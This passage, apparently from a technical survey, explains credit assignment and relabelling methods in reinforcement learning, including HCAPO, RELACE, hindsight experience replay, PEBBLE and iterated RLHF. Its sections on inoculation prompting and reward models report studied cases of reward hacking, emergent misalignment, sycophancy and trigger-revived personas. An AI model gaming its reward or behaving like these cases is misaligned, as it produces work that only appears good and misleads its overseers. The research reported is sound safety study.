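Tan and colleagues tested HCAPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cooling a potato and putting it on a table, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent must buy a product that matches a description. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the success rate rose from 66.1% with GRPO to 73.8% with HCAPO on WebShop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld. Agents trained with HCAPO also needed fewer steps on WebShop, about 5.8 on average against 7.8.

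Tan and colleagues took the figures for GRPO and a stronger competitor, GiGPO, from earlier papers. GiGPO compares what happened after different actions taken from the same state, without using hindsight scores. It reached 72.8% on WebShop and 90.8% on ALFWorld. HCAPO's lead over it was about one percentage point or less, well within the variation between training runs, so most of HCAPO's gain over GRPO may come from assigning credit to individual steps in any reasonable way.

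Hindsight scores can be too low for steps that were necessary but unremarkable. On ALFWorld, the model readily rated the action that cleaned an object as useful, but sometimes gave low scores to the steps that made the cleaning possible, such as walking to the right place or opening a container. To correct this, Tan and colleagues averaged each step's credit with that of the next step, which raised the success rate from 91.4% to 96.9%.

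The scores have even less effect in failed attempts. Failure earns a reward of 0, and 0 multiplied by any hindsight weight is still 0, so the weights cannot single out the good decisions in an attempt that a later mistake ruined.

### RELACE: how likely the action was beforehand

HCAPO changes the denominator of the original ratio. The 2019 formula divides an action's hindsight probability by that action's prior probability, whereas HCAPO divides by the average hindsight score of all the actions in the attempt. Tan and colleagues justify this by noting that an action's prior probability equals its average hindsight probability over all possible outcomes. But their denominator is a different quantity, because it averages over different actions under a single outcome.

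*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, October 2026) makes the criticism that an action may score highly in hindsight simply because it was already the obvious choice. The method scores each action once with the original prompt and once with a prompt that contains the outcome, and divides the second score by the first. It then divides this ratio by the average ratio for the attempt.

Suppose a successful shopping attempt has three actions with the following invented probabilities. The weights are shown before either method limits them to between 0.8 and 1.2.

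| Action | Probability beforehand | Probability given the outcome | HCAPO weight | RELACE weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the search page | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.29 | 0.75 |
| Pick the right product | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| Choose the size | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

HCAPO gives the most credit to opening the search page, which the agent would almost certainly have done anyway. RELACE gives it to picking the product, the only action that the outcome made more plausible. (HCAPO also flattens its scores before dividing, which would bring its weights closer together but leave their order unchanged.)

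RELACE then compares the weighted returns of actions taken from the same or nearly the same state, as GiGPO does with unweighted returns. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 82.3% on WebShop and 97.7% on ALFWorld. Chakrabarti and Indurthi ran their own method but took the scores for competing methods from earlier publications. RELACE used a discount factor of 0.6, against 0.95 for GiGPO. At 0.6, a success two steps later counts for 36% as much, which strongly favours short routes. Some of RELACE's lead could come from the discount factor or from other differences in training.

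The best evidence for the new denominator is a comparison of variants on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Weighting returns by the hindsight score alone gave 75.8%, and the full ratio gave 79.4%. The 3.6-point difference is in the expected direction, but the full method's results had a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

Even with the right denominator, neither method reproduces the 2019 formula. That formula applies the ratio to attempts that began with any action, while HCAPO and RELACE apply it only to the action the agent took, whose effect is already in the result. In the opening example, A would succeed 90% of the time and receive a weight of 1.5 for each success, so it would average 1.35 instead of 0.9. B would average 0.15 instead of 0.3. A still ranks above B, but the gap is twice as large as it should be. Chakrabarti and Indurthi acknowledge that their scores only approximate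 the hindsight probabilities and that the 2019 result doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate.

RELACE's hindsight prompt for WebShop introduces another difference. It replaces the customer's request with an instruction to reach the final page, much as goal relabelling would. The model therefore judges how sensible an action looks to an agent trying to reach that page, not how likely the action was given that the agent reached it. If an agent clicks on an irrelevant banner and happens to land on the right product, the click has a high hindsight probability, because few other routes lead there from the banner, but a model told to find the product would probably not recommend the click.

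The model under training also supplies the weights, so the agent has some influence over how credit is divided. In one RELACE run, the average hindsight score of the model's actions rose from 0.24 to 0.79 over 200 training steps. This could mean the actions became better suited to the outcomes, or partly that the model became better at predicting its own behaviour. The environment still determines whether an attempt succeeds, and the limits of 0.8 and 1.2 restrict the benefit of a high score.

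### GraphHCA: the ratio without a second prompt

*GraphHCA*, which came out a month before RELACE, avoids asking the model for a hindsight judgement. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, consider tasks in which an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state and the only outcome is success or failure. If Φ(s) is the probability of eventual success from state s, and s′ is the next state, the ratio becomes:

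h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

If A in the opening example moves the agent from a state with a 60% chance of success to one with a 90% chance, the ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, as before. GraphHCA credits the step with the logarithm of this ratio, log 1.5, or about 0.41. This makes it a close relative of RUDDER, which would credit the step with the difference, 0.3. The probability Φ is the ordinary value function for this kind of reward, so under these assumptions looking back gives no information that a good forecast would not.

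To estimate Φ, the program merges identical states from all attempts at a task into one graph and passes the final results back through it, with a small discount for each step. This takes less than 0.1% of the training time. It also uses failed attempts, because they may pass through states from which other attempts succeeded. But the method needs different attempts to reach the same states often, which is much more likely in a small simulated house than on the open web.

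The success rates of the three methods with the 7-billion-parameter model, next to the GRPO figures in the same papers, are as follows:

| Method | WebShop: GRPO | WebShop: new method | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 66.1% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| GraphHCA | 75.4% | 82.4% | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| RELACE | 75.0% | 82.3% | 83.3% | 97.7% |

The GRPO figures differ by about 9 points on WebShop and 10 on ALFWorld, although all three papers name the same model and tests. HCAPO's 73.8% on WebShop is higher than the GRPO figure in its own paper but lower than those in the other two. On ALFWorld, every new method clearly beats every GRPO figure. The ranking among the new methods is much less certain, since GraphHCA and RELACE are less than one point apart on both tests.

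### When even the sign of the credit is unknown

A higher success rate shows that a method helps training, but not that the actions given the most credit caused the success. Zhang's survey of 69 papers published up to 31 July 2026 describes when such a causal claim is possible.

The survey defines an action's causal credit as the difference in expected reward between two branches, one starting with the action the agent took and the other with a stated alternative. Both branches begin in the same situation and continue under the same policy and scoring rules. If researchers can restore the earlier situation exactly and run both branches many times, the average difference is an unbiased estimate of this credit. For the delivery robot, this means returning it to the depot and sending it out with the other key. For a language-model agent, researchers would have to restore the website or file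 system as well as the text of the conversation. Even then, feeding the same text back into the model may not reproduce its internal state exactly.

Without such a restoration, the record may not reveal whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an example that has a hidden variable. To make it concrete, suppose a server is in mode 0 or mode 1 with equal probability, and the log does not show which. The agent uses tool 0 in mode 0 and tool 1 in mode 1, and it always succeeds. There are at least two possible explanations, which differ only in what would have happened if the agent had used the other tool:

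| Hidden mode | Tool used | Result | Other tool, explanation 1 | Other tool, explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tool 0 | Success | Tool 1 succeeds | Tool 1 fails |
| 1 | Tool 1 | Success | Tool 0 fails | Tool 0 succeeds |

Under explanation 1, tool 1 works in both modes and tool 0 in only one, so choosing tool 1 over tool 0 raises the success rate by 1/2. Under explanation 2, the same choice lowers it by 1/2. Both explanations produce the same log: the same text, each tool used half the time, and success every time. No method that uses only this log can distinguish +1/2 from −1/2, however many attempts the log contains.

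The hindsight ratio fails here too. Every attempt succeeds, so the probability that each tool was chosen is 0.5 both before and after the outcome is known. The ratio is therefore 1, and both tools receive an advantage of zero, which is wrong under either explanation. The 2019 formula assumes that the state contains everything that affects both the choice of action and its result, but a text log often omits some of that information.

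Zhang therefore classifies scores based on a model's own probabilities as proxies, unless researchers have checked them against real interventions or continuations. Such scores can still be useful for training. Chakrabarti and Indurthi accept this limit, writing that their weights represent "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution." They leave the relationship between these weights and an action's actual usefulness to future work. ALFWorld and WebShop are good places to test that relationship because they are simulations. Researchers could return an attempt to an earlier step, replace the highest-weighted action with a different one, and measure how often the agent still succeeds.

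## Hindsight experience replay: scoring an attempt against a goal the agent did not have

Dividing credit for success is of little use to an agent that never succeeds. Hindsight experience replay addresses this by scoring the agent's attempt against a different goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it.

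### How the algorithm works

The policy takes the goal as an input along with the state, so one network can learn to reach many goals. The designer also needs a rule that gives, for any state, a goal that this state achieves. If the task is to push a box, that goal is simply the box's current position. Training then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a goal and the agent attempts it.
2. The program stores each step in a replay buffer with the original goal. The reward is −1 as long as the goal is unmet and 0 once the agent meets it.
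3. The program stores another copy of each step, in which the goal is something the agent actually reached, and recalculates the reward.
4. The agent learns from a random mix of both kinds of record.

Hindsight experience replay needs an off-policy learning algorithm, because the agent chose its actions while pursuing a different goal from the one used to score them. The recorded transitions are still valid under the new goal, since the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not what those actions do. For example, a given push moves a box the same distance whatever the robot was trying to achieve.

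The agent's own behaviour determines the new goal, but the agent gains nothing by failing on purpose. It learns from the relabelled copy only what to do when someone gives it that goal, and in tests the experimenter sets the goal.

### Bit-flipping and robot arms

In the simplest test, the agent sees a row of n bits, flips one per step, and has n steps to match a random target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion states, so an agent acting at random almost never succeeds. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, solved the task for up to 13 bits without hindsight replay and up to 50 with it.

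The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with seven joints that had to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a point beyond the arm's reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to the target. A standard off-policy algorithm solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rare states led to some progress on sliding, while hindsight replay solved all three tasks almost perfectly. For lifting, half of the training attempts started with the box already in the gripper, though the researchers later found a way to avoid this. Rewards based on the object's distance from the target failed on every task, with or without hindsight replay. These rewards penalised clumsy pushes, and some agents learned not to touch the box.

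The agent performed best when the substitute goals were states it reached later in the same attempt, with four or eight of them for each original goal. Only this way of choosing goals nearly solved the sliding task. With more than eight substitutes, performance fell because too few records of the original goals remained.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then ran the lifting policy on a physical arm, where it succeeded in two of five trials. It had trained on exact box positions, but the camera's estimates were slightly off. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm, it succeeded in all five.

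### When a success was luck

In these simulations, the same push in the same situation always has the same result. A path that reached a point once will reach it again, so the relabelled record is accurate. Blier and Ollivier (2021) proved in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that hindsight replay is unbiased in such environments if the agent can reach every goal from every starting point.

This argument fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a gamble reaches goal G 10% of the time and a safe route reaches it 60% of the time, and the agent tries each 100 times while aiming for G. Relabelling assigns a different goal to the attempts that missed G, so only the successful attempts produce a second record for G.

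| Records for goal G | Gamble | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Relabelled | 10 of 10 | 60 of 60 |
| Together | 20 of 110 (18%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |

The gamble now looks 1.8 times as good as it is, and the safe route looks 1.25 times as good. The safe route still ranks first, but this can change if the agent also gambles while aiming at other goals. Suppose it does so 3,000 times and lands on G 300 times. Relabelling adds the 300 hits as successes for G, but the 2,700 misses never count as failures to reach G. The gamble's record rises to 320 successes out of 410, or 78%, which puts it ahead of the safe route. The agent's behaviour can therefore distort its own training, because gambling more often while pursuing other goals makes the gamble look better for G.

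Blier and Ollivier built an extreme case by adding an action that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. They proved that hindsight replay overrates this action for every goal. In their experiments, the agent learned to choose it every time.

One remedy for the bias in hindsight replay is to draw the goal independently of what happened next. An agent very rarely reaches a randomly drawn goal, so the method calculates the reward's contribution directly instead of waiting for the agent to succeed. The resulting algorithms are unbiased even when outcomes depend partly on chance, but their updates are noisier, and they learn less efficiently than hindsight replay in deterministic environments.

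*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) keeps the hindsight goals but corrects their weight. It describes the fault as survivorship bias, and in one of its simulations a car learned to run a red light because of it. USHER multiplies each relabelled record by the probability, before the step's result is known, that the agent will reach the goal, divided by the same probability once the result is known. For a winning gamble, this weight is 0.1/1, so the relabelled success counts as 0.1, the gamble's true value. USHER also draws some goals at random, because lost gambles never appear among the relabelled records for G and so cannot be restored by weighting.

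In a ball-throwing task with a 50% chance of wind, USHER succeeded 75% of the time and ordinary hindsight replay 55%. In a simulated navigation task where an obstacle could block the short route, USHER succeeded nearly 100% of the time and hindsight replay about 50%. On a physical robot, USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and hindsight replay 4, but there were too few trials to tell whether one method was better. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update, and its guarantee holds only if the state contains everything relevant.

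Schramm and colleagues also reject the proof behind BHER, an earlier correction. The proof assumes that the result of a step is independent of the relabelled goal, but the program picks that goal from what happened after the step.

Researchers also use relabelling when old labels no longer fit. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, trained agents to practise various skills without any outside reward. Each skill has a numerical label, but its meaning depends on a network that keeps changing, so their method gives each stored attempt the label that the current network would assign. Relabelling could let the network make every label fit by treating all behaviour as nearly the same, so they added a penalty for labels that bunch together.

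### Policies that imitate lucky records

Upside-down reinforcement learning, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2019, and the Decision Transformer of 2021 use the return in place of a hindsight goal. A network learns from stored attempts to predict which action the agent took, given the state and the return that followed. Even a poor attempt is a valid training example, because it shows which actions led to the return it got. After training, the user specifies a high return, and the network outputs the kind of action that preceded high returns in the stored attempts.

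Luck causes the same trouble here. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a choice among three actions. The first always returns 1. The second returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. The third is a worse gamble that never returns exactly 1. The agent took each action a third of the time in the training data, so two thirds of the attempts that returned 1 used the first action and one third used the second. When asked for a return of 1, a network trained on this data copies these proportions and averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17. More data doesn't help because the proportions stay the same.

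Paster and colleagues proved that such a policy can reliably reach a target only if knowing the target reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. Their method, ESPER, sorts attempts into groups that reveal nothing about those events, so lucky and unlucky versions of the same behaviour end up together. It then labels each attempt with its group's average return. In the example, winning and losing gambles would both be labelled −2.5, and a policy asked for a return of 1 would choose only the safe action.

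In this gambling task, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0, while the Decision Transformer earned −0.02 even with the best choice of target. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81% of games and the Decision Transformer 57%. A strong method based on value estimates won 70%. ESPER's lead over that method is uncertain because each method had only three training runs. ESPER has to learn a reasonably good model of the environment, which isn't always possible.

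### Rewriting the instruction after the answer

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies hindsight replay to language models by treating the instruction as the goal. The model answers a question, a script checks the answer, and the program rewrites the instruction to fit the result. If the answer is wrong, the new instruction asks for a wrong answer. The model then learns from the rewritten pairs of instructions and answers by ordinary supervised training, with an extra loss term that discourages it from giving the same answer to different instructions.

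On 12 reasoning tasks with FLAN-T5-Large, a small model by current standards, this method beat PPO by 11.2% on average and a method that learns only from correct answers by 32.6%. Luck is a smaller problem here than in robotics because the script always gives the same text the same score. It matters more once a model acts on websites or other systems that respond unpredictably.

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) applies relabelling to language agents. BREW treats a failed attempt as a success at some other task and uses both versions to write advice for the agent's knowledge base. The original version shows what went wrong, and the relabelled one shows how to do the other task. BREW also runs the agent again on the new task, which may produce a different attempt and could show that the relabelled success was only luck. Relabelling raised success rates on all the benchmarks tested.

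### Inoculation prompting

Rewriting an instruction can also limit what a model learns from bad examples. Suppose the training data contains code that passes the visible test by hard-coding the answer. A model trained on it learns to answer ordinary requests this way, which is a form of reward hacking. In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the code unchanged but adds an instruction asking for this behaviour. The developer hopes the model will link the behaviour to the instruction and behave normally without it.

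Two groups tested the idea independently in 2025 and published it under the same name. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used four kinds of flawed data:

- **Code:** Every training solution was hard-coded. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still ended up better than before training.
- **Restaurant reviews:** In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings, a pattern that the researchers reversed in the test. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the false pattern had cost.
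- **Mathematics:** The user was always right in training, which taught the model to agree with wrong answers too. Most prompts stating that the user was correct reduced this.
- **Online arguments:** The training replies were persuasive but toxic. Four of five prompts made the model's replies less toxic than adding a safety instruction only at test time.

Small changes in wording could matter a lot. In the mathematics test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

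Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model misbehave much more widely. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this on three datasets. The models still showed the narrow behaviour, including insecure code, without being asked, perhaps because the prompt described malice in general.

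Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less overall. In support, they found that a prompt relying on an invented fact worked only after they had taught the model that fact. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. The explanation is incomplete, though, because in a fifth case the prompts drew out no reward hacking from the untrained model but still protected it.

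Both groups trained on fixed examples. For reinforcement learning, Wichers and colleagues describe a version in which the model answers the ordinary prompt and then trains on that answer under a prompt that requests the bad behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues developed this kind of prompt swap in 2025 and called it recontextualization. The reward and the judge stay the same, but the data is somewhat off-policy because the answer comes from a different prompt than the one used in the update.

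### When the unwanted behaviour returns

Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request. One of them, Qwen 2.5 base, hacked more when told to and followed more harmful instructions in general. Early experiments also suggested that inoculation's protection weakens with longer training.

A harder problem is that innocent prompts can bring the behaviour back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The inoculated model later gave misaligned answers under instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model.

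In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when a question had the same format as those 90. The researchers then inoculated ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without that instruction, seven of them called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With it, the rate was close to 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the persona. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer such triggers, so the outcome depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

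Anthropic has used inoculation in the reinforcement learning of its production models, where it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Reinforcement learning probably trains a model on its own answers, so Dubiński and colleagues tested whether using a model's own answers makes inoculation work better. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When they later repeated that prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Similar and opposite prompts triggered misalignment only when the model had trained on another model's answers. Training on their own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

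Using an invented word as the inoculation cue doesn't solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model trained with a made-up "quarantine" token in its prompts. Its misalignment score was 0.21 without a cue, 0.51 with a quarantine cue, and 0.43 when the prompt mentioned a simulation. Prompts that negated the cue often triggered the behaviour too.

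*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes replacing inoculation prompts with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. In its experiments, prompts often failed to draw out the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps the inoculation prompt but adds it only to examples that contain the unwanted behaviour. Clean examples get varied other prompts, including ones that negate the inoculation prompt, so that the model learns to behave well under similar wording.

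Developers may have to look inside the model to find the remaining triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal activity produced by different prompts in Qwen2.5 models. More of the suppressed behaviour came back when a prompt produced activity closer to that of the original inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did, which would explain why a search for suspicious phrases can miss a trigger. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours.

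## PEBBLE and iterated RLHF: re-scoring old behaviour with a newer reward model

Hindsight experience replay re-scores a stored attempt because the program has given it a new goal. A stored attempt can also need a new score because the reward model has changed. In RLHF, developers often retrain the reward model on new human feedback while the agent is still training. The agent's replay buffer then holds rewards from several versions of the model, which may score the same behaviour differently.

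Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B. The old reward model gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the new model reverses these. For each action, 80% of the records in the buffer still carry the old reward. If the agent values each action by its average stored reward, it values A at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and B at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so it keeps choosing A. If the program recalculates every stored reward with the new model, the averages become 0 for A and 1 for B, and the agent immediately prefers B.

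Without relabelling, the agent can keep making its old choice for a long time, because that choice determines which new records it collects. Suppose the buffer holds 100 records of each action and never discards any. An agent that always takes the action it values more adds only records of A, each with a reward of 0. The average for B stays at 0.2, and the average for A doesn't fall to 0.2 until the agent has taken A another 300 times.

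On-policy learning mostly avoids the problem, because the current reward model has scored all the data. But it requires much more experience, and the teacher has to keep giving feedback while the agent collects it.

### PEBBLE

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes an early way to avoid stale rewards in stored experience. The buffer held only what the agent saw and did, and the current reward model calculated the reward each time the agent drew a record from it.

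Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made relabelling an explicit step in training simulated robots:

1. The robot explores without any feedback, earning a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited.
2. A teacher watches pairs of short clips of its behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The program trains the reward model on all the comparisons so far.
4. The program recalculates the reward of every record in the buffer with the updated model.
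5. The robot learns from the buffer and adds new experience to it until the next round of comparisons.

The reward model learns from comparisons through a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over two clips, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

A difference of 1 between the sums gives a probability of about 73%. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probability as long as the clips are equally long. Two versions of a reward model can therefore predict the same preferences for every pair of clips but assign different rewards, so old rewards can be inconsistent with new ones even when the teacher's standard hasn't changed. Relabelling puts all the records back on one scale. It also makes records from the first phase useful for later learning, since they originally contained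 only the reward for exploring.

In most tests, the teacher was a script that chose the clip with the higher true reward, and the robot had no access to that reward. On three simulated locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained directly on the true reward. Lee and colleagues mainly compared PEBBLE with a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues, which they rebuilt with PPO, an on-policy algorithm. Even with up to 2,100 comparisons, this version did not match PPO trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six tasks with a robot arm.

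Besides relabelling, PEBBLE also adds the exploration phase and chooses its comparisons differently. Lee and colleagues therefore added the parts one at a time on a four-legged walker task, again with 1,400 comparisons. Relabelling alone improved performance significantly, and the exploration phase improved it further. These results come from ten runs, but only one task.

The researchers also ran experiments in which they acted as the teachers. A simulated two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's standard reward earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. A walker trained on 200 human comparisons instead of that reward learned to use both legs. Each of these experiments took at most an hour of human time.

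### What relabelling leaves in place

Relabelling corrects the data at once, but the agent still has to learn from the corrected data. In the example with A and B, suppose the agent has learned values of 1 for A and 0 for B from the old rewards, and each update moves these values a tenth of the way to the new rewards. B then overtakes A after seven updates. The correction takes longer if the agent uses one-step updates and the reward arrives many steps after the action.

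Relabelling also can't supply experience that the agent never had. Suppose the new reward model scores a third action, C, highest, but the old one gave the agent no reason to try it. The buffer has no record of where C leads. The teacher has never seen C in a clip either, so the reward model's score for it is a guess. PEBBLE's exploration phase helps because it fills the buffer with varied behaviour before any goal exists, but 10,000 steps can't cover everything a later goal might require.

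### A buffer with thousands of different rewards

Inconsistent rewards can do severe harm. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) trained small teams of agents with the off-policy algorithm QMIX and a buffer of 5,000 episodes. A language model turned an operator's instructions, such as "avoid collisions", into weights for five features of the situation. The weighted sum of these features was the potential for reward shaping.

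In the harshest condition, the language model produced new weights after every episode, while stored records kept their old rewards. The buffer could therefore hold rewards computed with thousands of different sets of weights. In a second condition, the weights stayed fixed for long phases. In a third, the program smoothed the changes by combining 20% of the new weights with 80% of the previous ones. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

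| Task | No shaping | New weights every episode | Fixed within phases | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover three landmarks | 74.4% | 15.2% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Collect food together | 0.1% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Win a small battle | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

On the landmark task, shaping rewards helped when they were stable but ruined learning when they changed every episode. They were only about 5% as large as the ordinary rewards, too small to drown them out. The weights stayed fixed within each episode, and the shaping rewards cancelled out as they should. The problem arose between episodes, when the agent combined a reward from one set of weights with value estimates learned from many others. On the food task, the agents almost never succeeded without shaping, so even inconsistent shaping was far better than none.

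The experiment doesn't show how much of the collapse came from stale rewards, because Keddouri and colleagues did not test relabelling. Relabelling would have made the stored rewards consistent with one another, but the target would still have moved after every episode. The learning algorithm also matters a great deal. When the researchers replaced QMIX with a simpler method of combining the agents' value estimates, success on the landmark task was 75.2% with weights that changed every episode and 80.0% without shaping.

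A single late change can do as much damage. Keddouri and colleagues took a trained team that covered the landmarks 80% of the time, set the weights to suit a new instruction, and trained the team for another 5,000 episodes. They did this with three instructions, and success fell to 0.5% or less each time. The weights stayed constant during this training, so a moving target cannot explain the drop.

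The team's value network is a more likely cause. Shaping lowers each state's value by that state's potential, so changing the potential makes the old estimates wrong almost everywhere, and relabelling the rewards would not correct them. But the researchers report no run that continued training from the old weights, so restarting training may have caused some of the damage.

### Iterated RLHF

Language models usually train on fresh answers, so they have no large buffer of old rewards. But developers keep old comparisons and have to decide what to do with them when they retrain the reward model. In each round of iterated RLHF, the current policy writes answers, people compare them, developers train a new reward model on the comparisons, and the policy trains against it. This is meant to reduce over-optimisation, in which the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality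 of its answers falls.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds with AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had only 70 million in the main tests. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose between them, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. Nearly every variant was run eight times.

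The researchers compared the options for three decisions:

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | The latest round; a sample from every round; all of them | All of them worked best |
| Which reward the policy trains on | The latest reward model; the average or minimum score of all versions; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
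| Where the policy starts each round | The original model; the last policy; a blend of earlier policies | The original model was the safest |

When all comparisons were kept and the policy was restarted from the original model, the gap between the two scores shrank each round. Policies that had moved far from the original model ended up with negative gold scores in the first round, but by the fourth, scores at the same distance stayed positive. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. With reward models of 160 million parameters, using the average or minimum score across all versions gave results close to those from keeping all the comparisons.

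Keeping everything helps partly because it provides more data. By the fourth round, the reward model had four times as many comparisons as one trained on the latest round alone. The simulation also favours old data because the gold model is fixed, so a comparison from the first round is still correct in the fourth. If human judges had changed their standard between rounds, their old comparisons would be stale labels too, and keeping them all would make the reward model worse.

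Restarting mattered because policies often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A variant with the same comparison sampling that restarted from the original model improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Once a policy nearly always answers in the same way, it rarely produces the better answers that a corrected reward model could reinforce. Blending earlier policies improved the average but did not help the worst runs recover. Restarting avoids this problem, but it discards the progress of earlier rounds and limits how far the policy can eventually improve.

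Iterated RLHF may not converge, even after many rounds. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's answers produces the same reward model. There is a proof that repeated retraining reaches a stable reward model, but it requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO can turn a small change in the reward into a large change in the policy, so the proof does not generally apply.

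### Updated and frozen judges

Keeping the reward model fixed avoids moving targets and stale labels, but it gives the policy unlimited time to find the model's mistakes. In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they stopped collecting new comparisons.

Much larger models still show this problem. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on counselling and story writing against fixed reward models in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. The reward models' scores kept rising, but quality on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories. Eventually, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

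They then updated the counselling reward model once. They added 15,000 comparisons to the existing set of about 30,000, marking down the habits the policy had exploited, and trained a new policy with the updated model. Quality again rose and then fell, and the new policy's exploits were mostly different ones. The reward models' scores on a standard accuracy test, 78.5% for the old one and 78.6% for the new one, gave hardly any warning of this. However, the researchers built the added comparisons from the old reward model's scores and a list of unwanted habits, without new human judgments, so the update contained less new information than a round of human feedback would have.

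Smaller and more frequent changes worked better. Baldo and colleagues propose a method that keeps the reward model fixed. Every five training steps, another language model looks for new habits that the reward model seems to reward, and each reply then loses 0.5 points for every listed habit it shows. With these penalties, the final scores were 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for stories, both higher than the best scores without them. The rewards change during training, but stale ones have little chance to build up because the program discards replies from policies more than eight steps old.

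Retraining a reward model can also make it worse. The next reward model trains on answers the policy writes, so the policy influences how its future answers are scored. Agents in two gridworlds discussed later can also influence their own future scoring. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a cycle in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces them. In one of the paper's simulations, where the true quality of every action was known, a policy trained with ordinary updates approached the best solution and then drifted away from it.

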